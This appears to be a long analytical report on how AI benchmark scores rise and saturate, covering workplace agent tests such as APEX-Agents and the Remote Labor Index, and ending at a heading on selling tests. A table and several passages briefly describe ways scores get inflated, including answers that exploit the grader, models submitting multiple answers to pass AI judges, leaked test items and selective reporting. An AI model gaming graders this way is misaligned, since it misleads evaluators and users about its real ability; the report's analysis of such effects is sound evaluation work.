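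Safety refusals can change a score too. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI let a second model answer the questions that Fable 5 refused. Fable 5 scored 93% on GPQA Diamond with this help, but 56% when refusals were counted as failures. Published figures can also change after a launch. TNW reports that OpenAI's page for GPT-6 Astra listed Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score first as 87.8%, then as 78%, then as 83%.

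A difference of a few points between two models in the table therefore means little, but scores have risen by much more than that. They rose from 8% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, and from 39% to over 90% on GPQA Diamond for several companies' models.

### How 3,765 benchmarks rose, stalled or disappeared

The tests in the table are famous, so they may not be typical. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. Its data come from Papers With Code, a website that collected published results, and end before the release of ChatGPT.

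They traced how the record on each benchmark rose over time and sorted the curves by shape. This needed at least five records spread over at least a year, which only 654 of the benchmarks had. Some benchmarks have several scoring measures, so there were 1,079 curves in all:

- 460 (43%) rose fairly steadily.
- 378 (35%) rose early and then flattened.
- 241 (22%) stayed nearly flat for a long time and then jumped.

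The flattened curves are hard to interpret. Ott and colleagues had no reliable ceiling for most benchmarks, so they measured each new record against the total gain between the first and last results. If *R* is a record, *A* the first result and *M* the last, the relative improvement at step *i* is

rᵢ = (Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁) / (M − A)

This measure can fail to distinguish a benchmark whose record scores stopped at 60% from one whose record scores stopped at 99%. Progress on the first may have stopped because the technology of the time could do no better, or because researchers lost interest.

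Only 51% of the benchmarks had results from three or more dates. Ott and colleagues also estimated, from a sample of 365 papers, that the website included about a third of record-setting results, so some benchmarks that seemed abandoned may have had progress that wasn't recorded there.

They concluded that many benchmarks quickly approach saturation or stagnation, but that progress on any one benchmark is hard to predict. The second conclusion matters more when interpreting a new low score, because more than a fifth of the curves would have looked like evidence of a lasting barrier until shortly before scores jumped.

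### Measuring saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text-only benchmarks for language models and defined saturation numerically. A benchmark is saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest score it seems to allow. If only the first condition is met, they call the benchmark stagnated.

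Their index uses the best score *s₁*, the fifth-best score *s₅* and the number of test items *n*. They first estimate how much the gap between the two scores could vary by chance:

SE = √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/√n + s₅(1 − s₅)/√n ]

They divide the actual gap by this figure and convert the result to a number between 0 and 1:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

A saturation index (*S*) of 0.7 or more counts as high, which means the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores is less than about 0.6 of its standard error. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. This 1-point gap has a standard error of 3.4 points, so the gap divided by its standard error (*R*) is about 0.30, and *S* is 0.92.

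By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated. That number depends heavily on one choice in the formula. The usual standard error divides by *n*, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of *n*, which treats a test of 500 questions as if it had about 22. They did this to stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. With the usual formula, the index for MATH-500 falls from 0.92 to about 0.14, which is odd because five models score over 98% on that test. When Akhtar and colleagues applied the usual formula to all 60 benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same one of their five saturation bands, but the ranking of the benchmarks changed little. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated.

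The index also leaves out the second part of the definition. It uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so a benchmark can have a high index while models still fail many of its tasks. LiveBench, a regularly updated test, had an index of 0.99 with top scores of only about 79%. A better model might have scored higher on some of the 29 benchmarks.

The share of benchmarks that were saturated was 42.9% among those less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a statistical model that included several features, age and test size had the most consistent effects. Larger tests had lower saturation, partly because the formula gives the same gap between models more weight when the test is larger. Making tests longer is still useful, because a longer test can separate models that a shorter one can't.

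Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that expert writing and deliberately difficult questions may delay saturation, but the crowdsourced tests in their sample were older, so the comparison is difficult. They cited ARC-AGI as an expert-written test that was not yet saturated. OpenAI's September page now lists scores for five models on each of the two older ARC tests. If each test has about 100 puzzles, those scores give a saturation index of about 0.97 for ARC-AGI-1 and 0.79 for ARC-AGI-2, so both would now count as saturated.

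### Hidden tests saturate too

Akhtar and colleagues also expected private benchmarks, whose test data outsiders can't see, to last longer than public ones. They found no meaningful difference and advise benchmark makers not to rely on secrecy alone.

The comparison included 56 public benchmarks but only four private ones, too few to rule out a large benefit from secrecy. If secrecy halved the share of benchmarks that saturate, from 48% to 24%, two or more of four private benchmarks would still be saturated about a quarter of the time, and the private group would look no better than the public one.

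A stronger reason to expect hidden tests to saturate is that models can learn to do the tasks. Keeping a test secret protects against contamination but can't prevent that learning. Akhtar and colleagues measured how close the top scores were to each other, which doesn't show whether scores on private tests reflected ability more accurately.

FrontierMath's hidden problems did not keep the benchmark hard for long, but they made the results easier to believe. Its problems are not public, yet models went from 13% to 97.6% on Tier 4 in less than a year. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has access to 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems and their solutions. Epoch kept the other 20 to itself. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10 of those 20 and only 5 of the 28, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain its score.

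### Arguing from the record to a new test

People often use this history to predict how scores on a new benchmark will change. Nine of the eleven benchmarks in the table started with a score below 50%, and seven of those nine are now above 85%. Of the other two, ARC-AGI-3 is above 85% in one of its two harnesses, and Humanity's Last Exam is still below 85%. Based on this record, someone could have guessed in January 2026 that the 24% score on APEX-Agents would not stay low for long.

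One weakness of this argument is that the table favors benchmarks that models beat. People remember GLUE and GPQA partly for that reason, while a benchmark that nobody improved on, or that nobody ran twice, is forgotten. Ott and colleagues could classify the curves of only 17% of their benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues drew mainly on tests that appeared in at least five developers' reports, and excluded tests without up-to-date results. We cannot tell from either study what share of all hard benchmarks AI systems eventually pass.

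Famous tests are a fairly good comparison for a new benchmark that AI companies are competing on, since they had the same kind of attention. They are a weaker guide to an obscure test that no developer is trying to improve on. A benchmark can also fall out of use because it was dull or badly maintained, which is little evidence of whether models could have passed it.

The eleven rows are also less independent than they look, and may reflect only a handful of separate advances. On Epoch AI's podcast, Greg Burnham, who leads the organization's benchmarking team, described three broad jumps in AI progress. Around the time of GPT-4, models became able to do many of the easier language tasks. Then came reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and later coding agents that started to work reliably. Each jump raised scores on several benchmarks at once. A new test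 that requires a different advance could take longer to pass.

Most of the tests also have a similar format. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the usual tasks as text-only, easy to grade and short enough for an expert to finish within a few hours. In May 2026, models were having more trouble with tests that departed from this format. Epoch's staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, then asked models which step of the manual first used each part. The best models scored about 40%, though people could do the task in well under half an hour. The speed at which AI systems passed earlier benchmarks should therefore be a better guide to their progress on the text questions of APEX-Agents than on the Remote Labor Index, which has long projects and visual output.

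Gema and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* that 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors. A model that answered every sound question correctly might still score around 94%, and a model that scored higher might have learned some of the mistakes. Because the last few points are a poor measure of what a model still has to learn, a benchmark can reasonably be called passed before scores reach 100%.

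Several benchmarks lasted longer than usual, most clearly ARC-AGI-1. Its best contest score rose only from about 20% in 2020 to about 34% in mid-2024, while models improved rapidly on almost everything else. Then OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 75.7% in December 2024. GPQA came out before reasoning models and was still unsaturated when they arrived. Burnham dates its saturation to the winter of 2025, two years after publication, and thinks it lasted because it was made carefully, with several experts reviewing and attempting each question. On SimpleBench, a set of common-sense trick questions, models took about a year and a half to get close to the average human score.

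These cases are a good reason not to predict when models will pass any one test. They are weaker evidence that a low score marks a permanent limit, since models eventually passed ARC-AGI-1 and GPQA and came close to human scores on SimpleBench.

### Are benchmarks wearing out faster?

The ARC series offers the best evidence that AI systems are passing hard benchmarks more quickly. Models took about five years to score above 75% on ARC-AGI-1. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's contest, notes that ARC-AGI-2 kept the same task format. Models took at most 18 months to pass 90% on it. ARC-AGI-3 lasted about six months if we accept the score from OpenAI's harness, but models are still some way from saturating it in the standard harness.

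Before ARC Prize launched its third test, it expected that even a model able to finish the games would need many more moves than a person. But GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting in OpenAI's harness, used fewer moves than the median successful human on 96% of the levels. Tom Adamczewski, an engineer at Epoch, said on the podcast that models had already saturated many of the early tasks in MirrorCode, a programming benchmark, while he was still building it.

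Other rows don't fit a steady trend. GLUE lasted 14 months in 2018 and 2019, less than GPQA's two years. Humanity's Last Exam is nearly two years old, and AI systems can still score higher on it. ARC-AGI-1's five years also began when language models were far weaker, whereas ARC-AGI-2 came out after o3 had already done well on the same kind of puzzle.

Lists of saturated benchmarks also make recent benchmarks look short-lived, even if benchmarks last as long as they used to. A test published in March 2026 can appear in a December 2026 list only if models saturated it within nine months, so the list leaves out tests from the same month that will last three years. A proper estimate would follow every benchmark released in each year, including those that models haven't passed, and compare how many survived to the same age.

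Akhtar and colleagues compared benchmarks of different ages at one point in time. Their figure of 42.9% shows that saturation within two years is common among widely used tests, but it can't show whether saturation has sped up, because they have no figure for tests that were equally new in 2020. Ott and colleagues reported in 2022 that fast saturation had already become more pronounced in recent years, so concern about it predates today's models.

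On the podcast, the host said that most benchmarks now last months and that very good ones last a year or two. This is an informed impression, and it is plausible given that AI systems have beaten FrontierMath Tier 4 and the ARC tests. One to two years is a reasonable guess for a hard, well-made test that AI companies care about, but the history of ARC-AGI-1 and the current state of Humanity's Last Exam show that the guess could be far off.

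## How fast have scores on workplace benchmarks risen?

Hard benchmarks that AI companies compete on have often lasted a year or two, and APEX-Agents may not last that long. The best score on it rose from 24% in January 2026 to 84% in November. Scores on other workplace benchmarks have also risen, but by less. APEX-Agents has two rows in this table because Mercor revised the test in September.

| Benchmark | Early top score | Later top score | Basis of comparison |
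|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 47.6% (autumn 2025) | 83.0% (March 2026) | Same measure |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (July 2026) | Same projects, much stronger harness |
| APEX-Agents, original | 24.0% (January 2026) | 43.5% (late July 2026) | Same 480 tasks |
| APEX-Agents 1.1 | 68.6% (September 2026) | 84.2% (November 2026) | Same 240 tasks |
| Agents' Last Exam | 24.0% (June 2026) | 45.9% (November 2026) | Same measure, revised version |

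### APEX-Agents before the revision

Gemini 3 Flash led the APEX-Agents benchmark in January with 24.0%, and Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 30% by February. A few months later, Mercor's *Gemini 3.5 Flash tops all APEX-Agents leaderboards* reported a much bigger jump, to 49.6%. Yet according to Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard*, Claude Opus 5 took the lead in late July with a lower score, 43.5%.

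Bennett and colleagues explain that the record score dropped because Mercor had removed or withheld the scores of models that gave multiple answers. Gemini 3.5 Flash was presumably one of these models, since another model took the lead with a lower score. The safest figure for the end of the original version is therefore 43.5%.

OpenAI's models allow a cleaner comparison over the same period. GPT-5 scored 18.3% and GPT-5.2 scored 23.0% in the launch study. Mercor's *Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 land on APEX*, from July, lists 34.9% for GPT-5.4, 38.5% for GPT-5.5 and 37.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With extra reasoning and OpenAI's "pro" mode, Sol used several times as many tokens but reached only 40.0%. Progress on the original tasks seemed to be slowing at around 40%.

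Sol's repeated runs suggest why. Sol, OpenAI's latest model, passed 28% of the tasks on all four attempts and failed 51% on all four. In January, GPT-5.2 had failed 60% on all eight of its attempts, so half a year of better models had brought some new tasks within reach. Some of the tasks Sol never passed were simply hard, but others had a flaw that no model could have overcome, because the prompt and files didn't specify which of several defensible answers the rubric required.

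### What Mercor changed in version 1.1

Mercor's experts audited the tasks three times and kept 80 for each profession. In the first two audits, they checked that each task had a single correct answer and enough information to find it. In the third, they checked that the clarifying information in the project files was fair.

Bennett and colleagues give the example of a leveraged buyout model, a spreadsheet for valuing a company purchase funded largely by debt. A banker building one might use either the mean or the median of a set of figures. If nobody has stated a preference, an AI model can use the median, do everything else correctly and still fail because the rubric used the mean. In version 1.1, the preference is somewhere in the emails, spreadsheets or other documents. The prompt still leaves it out, as a colleague in a real bank would, but the agent's standing instructions include a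 note that such information may be in the files.

Models differed widely in their use of these clues. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the project's communications on 93.1% of runs, while Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so on only about 15%. Compared task by task, Pass@1 was 24.3 points higher for Claude Fable 5.1 and 29.7 points higher for Kimi K3 when the model searched. These are correlations, and runs that begin with a careful search may be better in other ways. But differences this large make it plausible that missing information had substantially lowered models' scores on the original version.

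Mercor's engineers also went through 26,302 runs to see which software packages agents tried to use, and installed every package that had appeared at least 25 times.

Other features of the test barely changed or became stricter, according to the dataset card for Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1* and its listing on Harbor Hub, a site for running agent benchmarks.

| | Original | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
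| Tasks | 480 | 240 |
| Simulated projects | 33 | 31 |
| Average criteria per task | 4.06 | 3.98 |
| Tasks that require a file as output | 12.1% | 14.2% |
| Step limit | 250 | 100 |
| Judge model | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash, with instructions to fail multiple answers |

So neither shorter rubrics nor a shift towards easy text replies can explain the higher scores. In the launch study, Vidgen and colleagues found that the three leading models scored 5 to 7 points lower on tasks that required a file, and version 1.1 has slightly more of those tasks.

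The new judge probably lowered scores. On a hand-labelled sample, it wrongly rejected 8.0% of the criteria that answers had met, compared with 5.3% for a judge without the special instructions. The error rate on ordinary answers must be lower, because the best model now passes about 95% of the consulting tasks. Those tasks average 4.34 criteria each, so if the judge made independent errors at a rate of 8.0%, even a perfect agent would pass only about 70% of them. The labelled sample probably had unusually many borderline answers.

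Bennett and colleagues report that clearer tasks raised scores overall, despite the stricter grading. The 24% and 84% scores therefore come from two different tests.

### How much of the rise from 24% to 84% is real?

On the original tasks, the best score rose 19.5 points between January and late July. On the revised tasks, it rose 15.6 points between September and November. Together, these rises account for 35 of the 60 points. Mercor reported a score of 82.4% for Gemini 4 Argon in its *APEX newsletter* in October, and listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 84.2% in mid-November, with a margin of error of 4.3 points.

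The other 25 points are the gap between Opus 5's 43.5% on the old version and Fable 5.1's 68.6% on the new one. Both the model and the test changed. Running one model on both versions could separate their effects, but Mercor doesn't seem to have published Pass@1 scores on both versions for any model.

Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 are similar enough to give a rough estimate of how much of the 25-point gap comes from the revision. On APEX-SWE, Mercor's software engineering benchmark, Opus 5 scores 63.7% and Fable 5.1 scores 63.6%. They score 62.2% and 62.6% on a hardware design test, and 92.0% and 93.0% on the academic test MMLU-Pro. Fable 5.1 is about three points ahead on SWE-bench Verified. If the two models are equally good at professional tasks, the whole gap comes from the revision.

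Adding 25 points to every old score would be too crude, because a clearer test can't help much with tasks that a model already passes. It is better to use odds, the number of passes for each failure:

odds = p / (1 − p)

On this assumption, the revision multiplied the odds of passing by about 2.8, from 0.77 passes per failure (Opus 5's 43.5%) to 2.18 (Fable 5.1's 68.6%). Gemini 3 Flash scored 24.0% in January, or 0.32 passes per failure. The same adjustment raises that to 0.90, or a score of about 47%, so the rise to Gemini 4 Carbon's 84% on the revised test would have been 37 points. Dividing Gemini 4 Carbon's odds by 2.8 gives it a score of about 65% on the original tasks, which would be a rise of 41 points.

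By this estimate, between three-fifths and two-thirds of the published rise comes from models getting better at this kind of task. If the estimate is wrong, I expect it is too low.

If Fable 5.1 is in fact better at professional work, more of the rise in scores came from better models and less from the benchmark's revision. Gemini 3 Flash might also have scored below 47% on version 1.1, since some older models lost over 20 points on that version for giving multiple answers.

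An independent run gives some support to the estimate of about 65% for the strongest model. In Artificial Analysis' *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark*, Qwen4 Max leads with 59.1%. The tasks are probably the original ones, because Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 47.1%, close to the 49.6% that Mercor first reported. The comparison is weaker if Artificial Analysis doesn't penalise multiple answers.

### The Remote Labor Index: from 6 projects to 38

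The best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed 2.5% of its 240 projects in October 2025. The record then rose to 4.2% with Claude Opus 4.6, and to 15.8% in July with Claude Fable 5.

Fable 5's current score is 15.8%, but some reports, including The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, give it as 16.1%. US export controls interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. A score of 16.1% is 35 passes out of 218, and it would have fallen to 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed the other 22 projects. The current score matches 38 passes out of 240, so the evaluators apparently finished the run later and found three more passes.

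The July tests also gave agents far more time, software and money, plus a second agent to criticise the work, which could have raised scores a lot. Scale Labs found that 35.7% of failures in the early tests involved incomplete work, such as truncated videos or missing files, which a longer run and a critic might well fix. Poor quality was more common, at 45.6%, and is probably harder to fix that way.

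Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% with the new harness, about 6 points above the launch record. Fable 5 scored 7.5 points higher than Opus 4.8. So even if the harness explained all of Opus 4.8's gain, a better model, helped somewhat by Fable 5's larger budget, probably accounts for at least half of the total rise.

The July results seem to be the latest. Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and the Gemini 4 models came out after that and have no scores yet. Testing each new model is slow and expensive because human evaluators have to open and inspect every deliverable.

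### GDPval and its imitators

The share of GDPval comparisons in which the top model matched or beat professionals rose from 47.6% at launch to about 74% in February 2026. In March, OpenAI reported 83.0% for GPT-5.4.

Other organisations have published scores on the same tasks using different graders. Mercor lists 88.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 on GDPval. According to Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology*, this is a mean score from an AI judge on 213 of the public tasks. The series from 47.6% to 83.0% measures the share of comparisons won or tied against a professional, so Mercor's score can't extend it. Artificial Analysis also uses the GDPval tasks, but it compares models with each other and publishes Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. These ratings have no upper limit and no fixed relation to a human professional's work.

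Grading by an AI judge is a concern because OpenAI's own automated grader for GDPval agreed with experts about 5 percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other, according to the Center for AI Safety. The top five models on Mercor's version also score between 86.6% and 88.3%, so it can no longer do much to distinguish between them.

### Agents' Last Exam

A group at UC Berkeley launched Agents' Last Exam in June 2026. Its tasks include laying out a circuit board, calculating legal fees from a billing register and finding the cause of a failing payment system. Ordinary code grades the results against hidden reference answers, which avoids the risk of an AI judge accepting a persuasive but wrong answer.

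When Agents' Last Exam launched, GPT-5.5 completed 24.0% of tasks in OpenAI's Codex harness and had a mean score of 42.8% with partial credit, according to the Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*. In Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, from November, Gemini 4 Carbon completed 45.9% of tasks and had a mean score of 77.4%.

The scores use the same measure but may cover different tasks, because the organisers plan to replace some of the public tasks about every six months. The safest comparison is within version 1.1, which has 122 public tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, a summer model, completed 30.3% of them (37 tasks) in Codex, and GPT-6 Astra completed 42.6% (52 tasks) in the same harness. A large part of the improvement since June is therefore probably real.

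At launch, the benchmark had three levels of difficulty, and most agents scored 0.0% on the hardest. Snorkel AI's November results don't give separate scores for each level, so the overall rise could have come mainly from the easier tasks.

### Where the best systems still score low

Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers, released its Legal Agent Benchmark (Harvey LAB) in May 2026. It has 1,749 tasks from 24 areas of law, and agents must produce finished documents such as memos, contracts and redlines (drafts with marked changes). Gemini 4 Argon had the best score, 27.4%, on Mercor's November list.

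That is low, but it is a long way above what earlier models managed. Mercor's *Harvey LAB* listed these scores for Google's models in August:

- Gemini 3.1 Pro: 0.1%
- Gemini 3.5 Flash: 0.7%
- Gemini 3.6 Flash: 4.1%
- Gemini 3.7 Flash: 9.3%

GPT-5.5 scored 4.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 9.4%. Models from earlier in the year had scored close to zero, which the 27.4% figure alone doesn't show.

Snorkel AI lists several more workplace tests with low top scores. The best agent passes 15.8% of tasks on MBABench 2.0, which involves building financial models in spreadsheets. The top scores are 18.4% on a test of sales and revenue operations, 21.2% on a general test called WorkplaceAgents, and 25.1% on SnorkelFinance 2.0. The harness affects scores on these tests too. GPT-6 Astra scored 15.8% on MBABench in Codex and half as much in ChatGPT.

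### Which tests move fast?

Percentage points are a poor way to compare how fast scores rose on tests that started at 2.5% and 47.6%. Changes in odds are a fairer measure because they account for the different starting scores.

| Benchmark | Rise in points | Odds of passing multiplied by | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 35 | 5.4 | 5 or 6 |
| Remote Labor Index | 13 | 7.3 | 9 |
| APEX-Agents, original | 20 | 2.4 | 6 |
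| APEX-Agents 1.1 | 16 | 2.4 | 2 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 22 | 2.7 | 5 |

The Remote Labor Index had the smallest rise in points but the largest in odds, though the harness accounts for some of the rise. Harvey LAB looks similar, with the odds of passing a task rising almost ninefold between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Scores on these tests are low mainly because they started low, and there is little sign that models improve on them more slowly than on other benchmarks.

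Changes in odds need careful reading when the starting score is near zero, because a handful of lucky passes can multiply them. And a client with 100 projects cares that the agent can now do 13 more of them, regardless of how much the odds have changed.

The type of output required explains some of the differences in scores between benchmarks. About 86% of the tasks in APEX-Agents 1.1 need only a text reply, while Harvey LAB, MBABench and the Remote Labor Index all require finished files. But output type doesn't explain why scores within APEX-Agents are higher in banking than in law. A quarter of the banking tasks require a file, twice the share in law, yet the best score is 86.9% in banking and 76.7% in law, according to Mercor. Consulting had the lowest top score of the three professions in January and now has the highest, 95.3%.

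Progress on legal work isn't slow on every benchmark either. Of the five Snorkel tests that simulate a company's systems, the legal one has the highest top score, 46.0%.

All-or-nothing grading is a more consistent part of the explanation. Gemini 4 Carbon earns 77.4% of the available credit on Agents' Last Exam but completes only 45.9% of the tasks. In July, Grok 4.5 had a mean score of 52.2% on the APEX-Agents law tasks and passed 25.4% of them. When a model is usually one or two mistakes away from passing, a modest improvement can raise the pass rate suddenly, so low scores on strict tests may be less stable than they look.

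### Why headlines about failure keep coming back

The top score was 24.0% both when APEX-Agents launched in January and when Agents' Last Exam launched in June, so even the leading models failed about three out of four professional tasks. But June's leader, GPT-5.5, was better than January's, scoring 38.5% on the original APEX-Agents tasks.

Scores on new benchmarks start low because benchmark makers look for work that current models can't do. As models improve, the makers find harder work, and scores on the next benchmark start low again.

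Suppose a new benchmark comes out every six months, the best model always scores 25% on it at release, and the odds of passing any given test rise 2.4-fold every six months, as they did on the original APEX-Agents. Over two years, the best score on the first benchmark would rise from 25% to about 44%, 66%, 82% and then 92%. But all five benchmarks released in that time would have started with a top score of 25%, so journalists could have reported the same low score five times.

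Scores can drop when a benchmark gets a harder version. On Terminal-Bench, a series of tests in which agents work by typing commands, GPT-6 Astra scores 86.1% on version 2.1, from January 2026, and 54.5% on the harder version 4.0, from August. Mercor also introduced a difficult new benchmark, APEX-Accounting, which it built with the finance company Ramp. Mercor's *Model releases* announced it with the line "No frontier model can reliably close the books." By mid-November the top score was 71.5%.

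At any one time, scores vary so much between benchmarks that a writer can report a high or a low number by choosing which benchmark to cite. In autumn 2026, Gemini 4 Argon scored 82.4% on APEX-Agents 1.1, 58.1% on a test of customer support at a bank, 40.2% on Agents' Last Exam, 27.4% on Harvey LAB and 21.2% on WorkplaceAgents.

The new low scores are still accurate. As long as benchmark makers can easily find paid professional work that the best models fail, those models can't do everything in the job. But a launch score can't show whether the amount of such work is shrinking. To find out, researchers need to keep running new models on old tasks, or run old models on new ones, as Mercor did with Harvey LAB. Benchmark makers could also help by reporting how many draft tasks they discard because a model has already passed them. If that number rose from one year to the next while launch scores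 stayed at 25%, it would be good evidence that failures were getting harder to find.

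## What do developers do to raise a score once a test is public?

When Mercor put APEX-Agents online in January 2026, AI developers could see what its tasks looked like and how the judge would grade them. Developers can then try to raise a model's score in several ways, only some of which make the model more useful to a bank or a law firm.

| Route | What the developer changes | Does the model get better at work? |
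|---|---|---|
| Stronger general model | The whole training process | Yes, and probably at many kinds of work |
| Better harness, more computation | Tools, time and spending per task | Yes, for employers who pay for the same setup |
| Look-alike training | Adds new tasks of the same kind to the training | Yes at similar tasks, less certainly at others |
| Answers that exploit the grader | The form of the reply | No |
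| Leaked test items | Adds the test itself to the training | Hardly |
| Selective reporting | Which version or result the public sees | Hardly |

Developers can raise a score by improving their models generally. A new model that is better at mathematics, programming and reading long documents will also do better on banking tasks, including many that are not in any benchmark.

### Spending more on each task

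Extra computation can greatly raise a score without any change to the model. Kern, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, capped what models could spend on each task in Mercor's accounting benchmark. Claude Fable 5 met 11.8% of the rubric criteria with a $1 cap and 55.2% with a $50 cap. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 barely improved under higher caps. At the highest cap, it spent about $5 per run, compared with Fable 5's $32, and the two models scored within four points of each other.

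The harness mattered much less in this case. A harness that the finance company Ramp helped design for accounting raised scores by an average of 1.2 points over Mercor's standard one. Repairing a faulty harness can raise scores more, as Mercor found with its untrained Qwen model.

An employer can buy the same improvement, and $32 is less than many accountants earn in an hour. The gain from a bigger budget is therefore real, but a published score applies only to a firm that spends about as much. The firm would also have to check the work, because even the most consistent model solved only 2.6% of the accounting tasks in all eight runs.

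### Look-alike training, step by step

Look-alike training uses new tasks of the same kind as a benchmark's, but none of the benchmark's own. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a grade and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a good one. For office work, it goes roughly like this:

1. Professionals build a simulated company, with files and software, and write tasks and rubrics for it.
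2. The training software opens a fresh copy of the company and has the model attempt one task several times. Mercor's latest study used 16 attempts.
3. A grader, often a second AI model, applies the rubric to each result and turns its verdict into a number, the reward.
4. The software compares the attempts. It adjusts the model so that the steps in the better attempts become more likely and the steps in the worse ones less likely.
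5. The adjusted model moves on to other tasks.

In a simple version of step 4, each attempt counts according to how far its reward *rᵢ* is from the average reward *r̄* for that task:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

If 4 of 16 attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25. The software reinforces each passing attempt with a weight of +0.75 and discourages each failing one with a weight of −0.25. If all 16 attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

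Training tasks therefore have to be hard, but not so hard that the model never passes them. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and companies that build training tasks, and heard that buyers want a model to pass a task at least 2% or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Once a model passes a task about 70% of the time, a developer might replace it with a harder one.

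Developers can train a model without showing it which steps were good. *Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) gives an example from a first training run in January. The task was to check whether a company's payouts to its shareholders complied with US tax law. Before training, the open-weight model GLM 4.6 read the payment schedule and tax returns, assumed they were correct, and wrote a professional-looking memo saying the company was substantially compliant. After training, it read the relevant sections of the tax code, wrote short programs to check the payments, and found that one shareholder had received too much in 2022 and 2024.

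That run used 874 tasks and nearly doubled the model's Pass@1 on APEX-Agents from 3.8%. A second run in February used almost 2,000 tasks and a newer model, GLM-4.7. Foody, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* that the trained model ranked first in corporate law with 26.6%. It ran code at least once on 98% of its attempts, compared with 19% for the untrained GLM-4.7, and averaged 43 steps instead of 72. However, the researchers tested the untrained model in a different harness, so training may not explain the whole difference.

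### Mercor's September study

The most detailed account comes from the September 2026 study in which Mercor measured the effect of harness repairs. Mercor's engineers and the team behind SkyRL, a public software package for reinforcement learning, then trained that Qwen model and a much larger one on 1,928 tasks in consulting, banking and corporate law. The tasks have the same form as those in APEX-Agents, but none of their prompts or simulated companies appear in the benchmark.

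The researchers first trained the model on just 32 of the tasks to check that they were learnable. The model made much less progress on tasks that asked for a changed file than on those that asked for a text reply, because the grader used unreliable software to extract the changes from files. When the researchers replaced that software, the model began to learn the file tasks too.

They then used the smaller model to compare training methods. Giving every task equal weight added 3.9 points, the most of any single change. Previously, the tasks with the longest attempts had dominated. Reminding the model to finish when it was running out of room added 3.0 points, even though the researchers removed the reminder for the test.

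The larger model's Pass@1 on the 480 original APEX-Agents tasks rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. The smaller model gained a similar amount, enough to overtake Claude Opus 4.5, which had scored 18.4% at launch. The score from a single run can vary by one to three points, so gains of this size can't be due to chance.

Training can also teach a model the quirks of one harness. To check for this, the researchers gave the models the same 480 tasks in OpenCode, where agents work by writing code and editing files. OpenCode has no special tools for email or spreadsheets. Most of the improvement remained. The smaller model retained more of it, probably because it had come to rely on code during training, while the larger one kept using the special tools.

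The gains also carried over to Terminal-Bench 2.1, which uses different tasks and a different harness, and the smaller model again benefited more. This is the better evidence of general improvement, because Terminal-Bench grades work with its own tests, so learning what Mercor's rubrics reward wouldn't help. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA barely changed, so the models seem to have learned better working habits, such as checking figures with code, more than new facts or better reasoning.

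Training on material that resembles a test doesn't always help as much with other tasks. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. When they raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. Knowing what Arena users like in an answer is perhaps a narrower skill than working through a folder of documents.

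### How much of the rise could this explain?

Mercor's training roughly doubled the larger model's odds of passing an APEX-Agents task, from 0.19 passes per failure to 0.38. If the same training had doubled the odds for Gemini 3 Flash, the January leader, its score would have risen from 24% to about 38%. The best score on those tasks in late July was 43.5%, so one round of training on look-alike tasks could have produced nearly three-quarters of the rise since January.

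This calculation shows only that the effect is large enough to matter. The leading models may already have had plenty of similar training by January, in which case another 2,000 tasks would have added less. But large developers can afford far more than 2,000 tasks.

These points can reflect real improvement, so it would be wrong to subtract them. A bank that wants an agent to find the right accounts and use them in a valuation should benefit if the agent has practised that work. But practice aimed at a test makes the test less representative. A few hundred tasks in three professions are supposed to stand for a much wider range of office work. If a developer trains heavily on those three professions, its model's score will overstate how well the model handles insurance claims or school budgets, even if every point is a real improvement in banking.

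### Selling the test and the practice tasks

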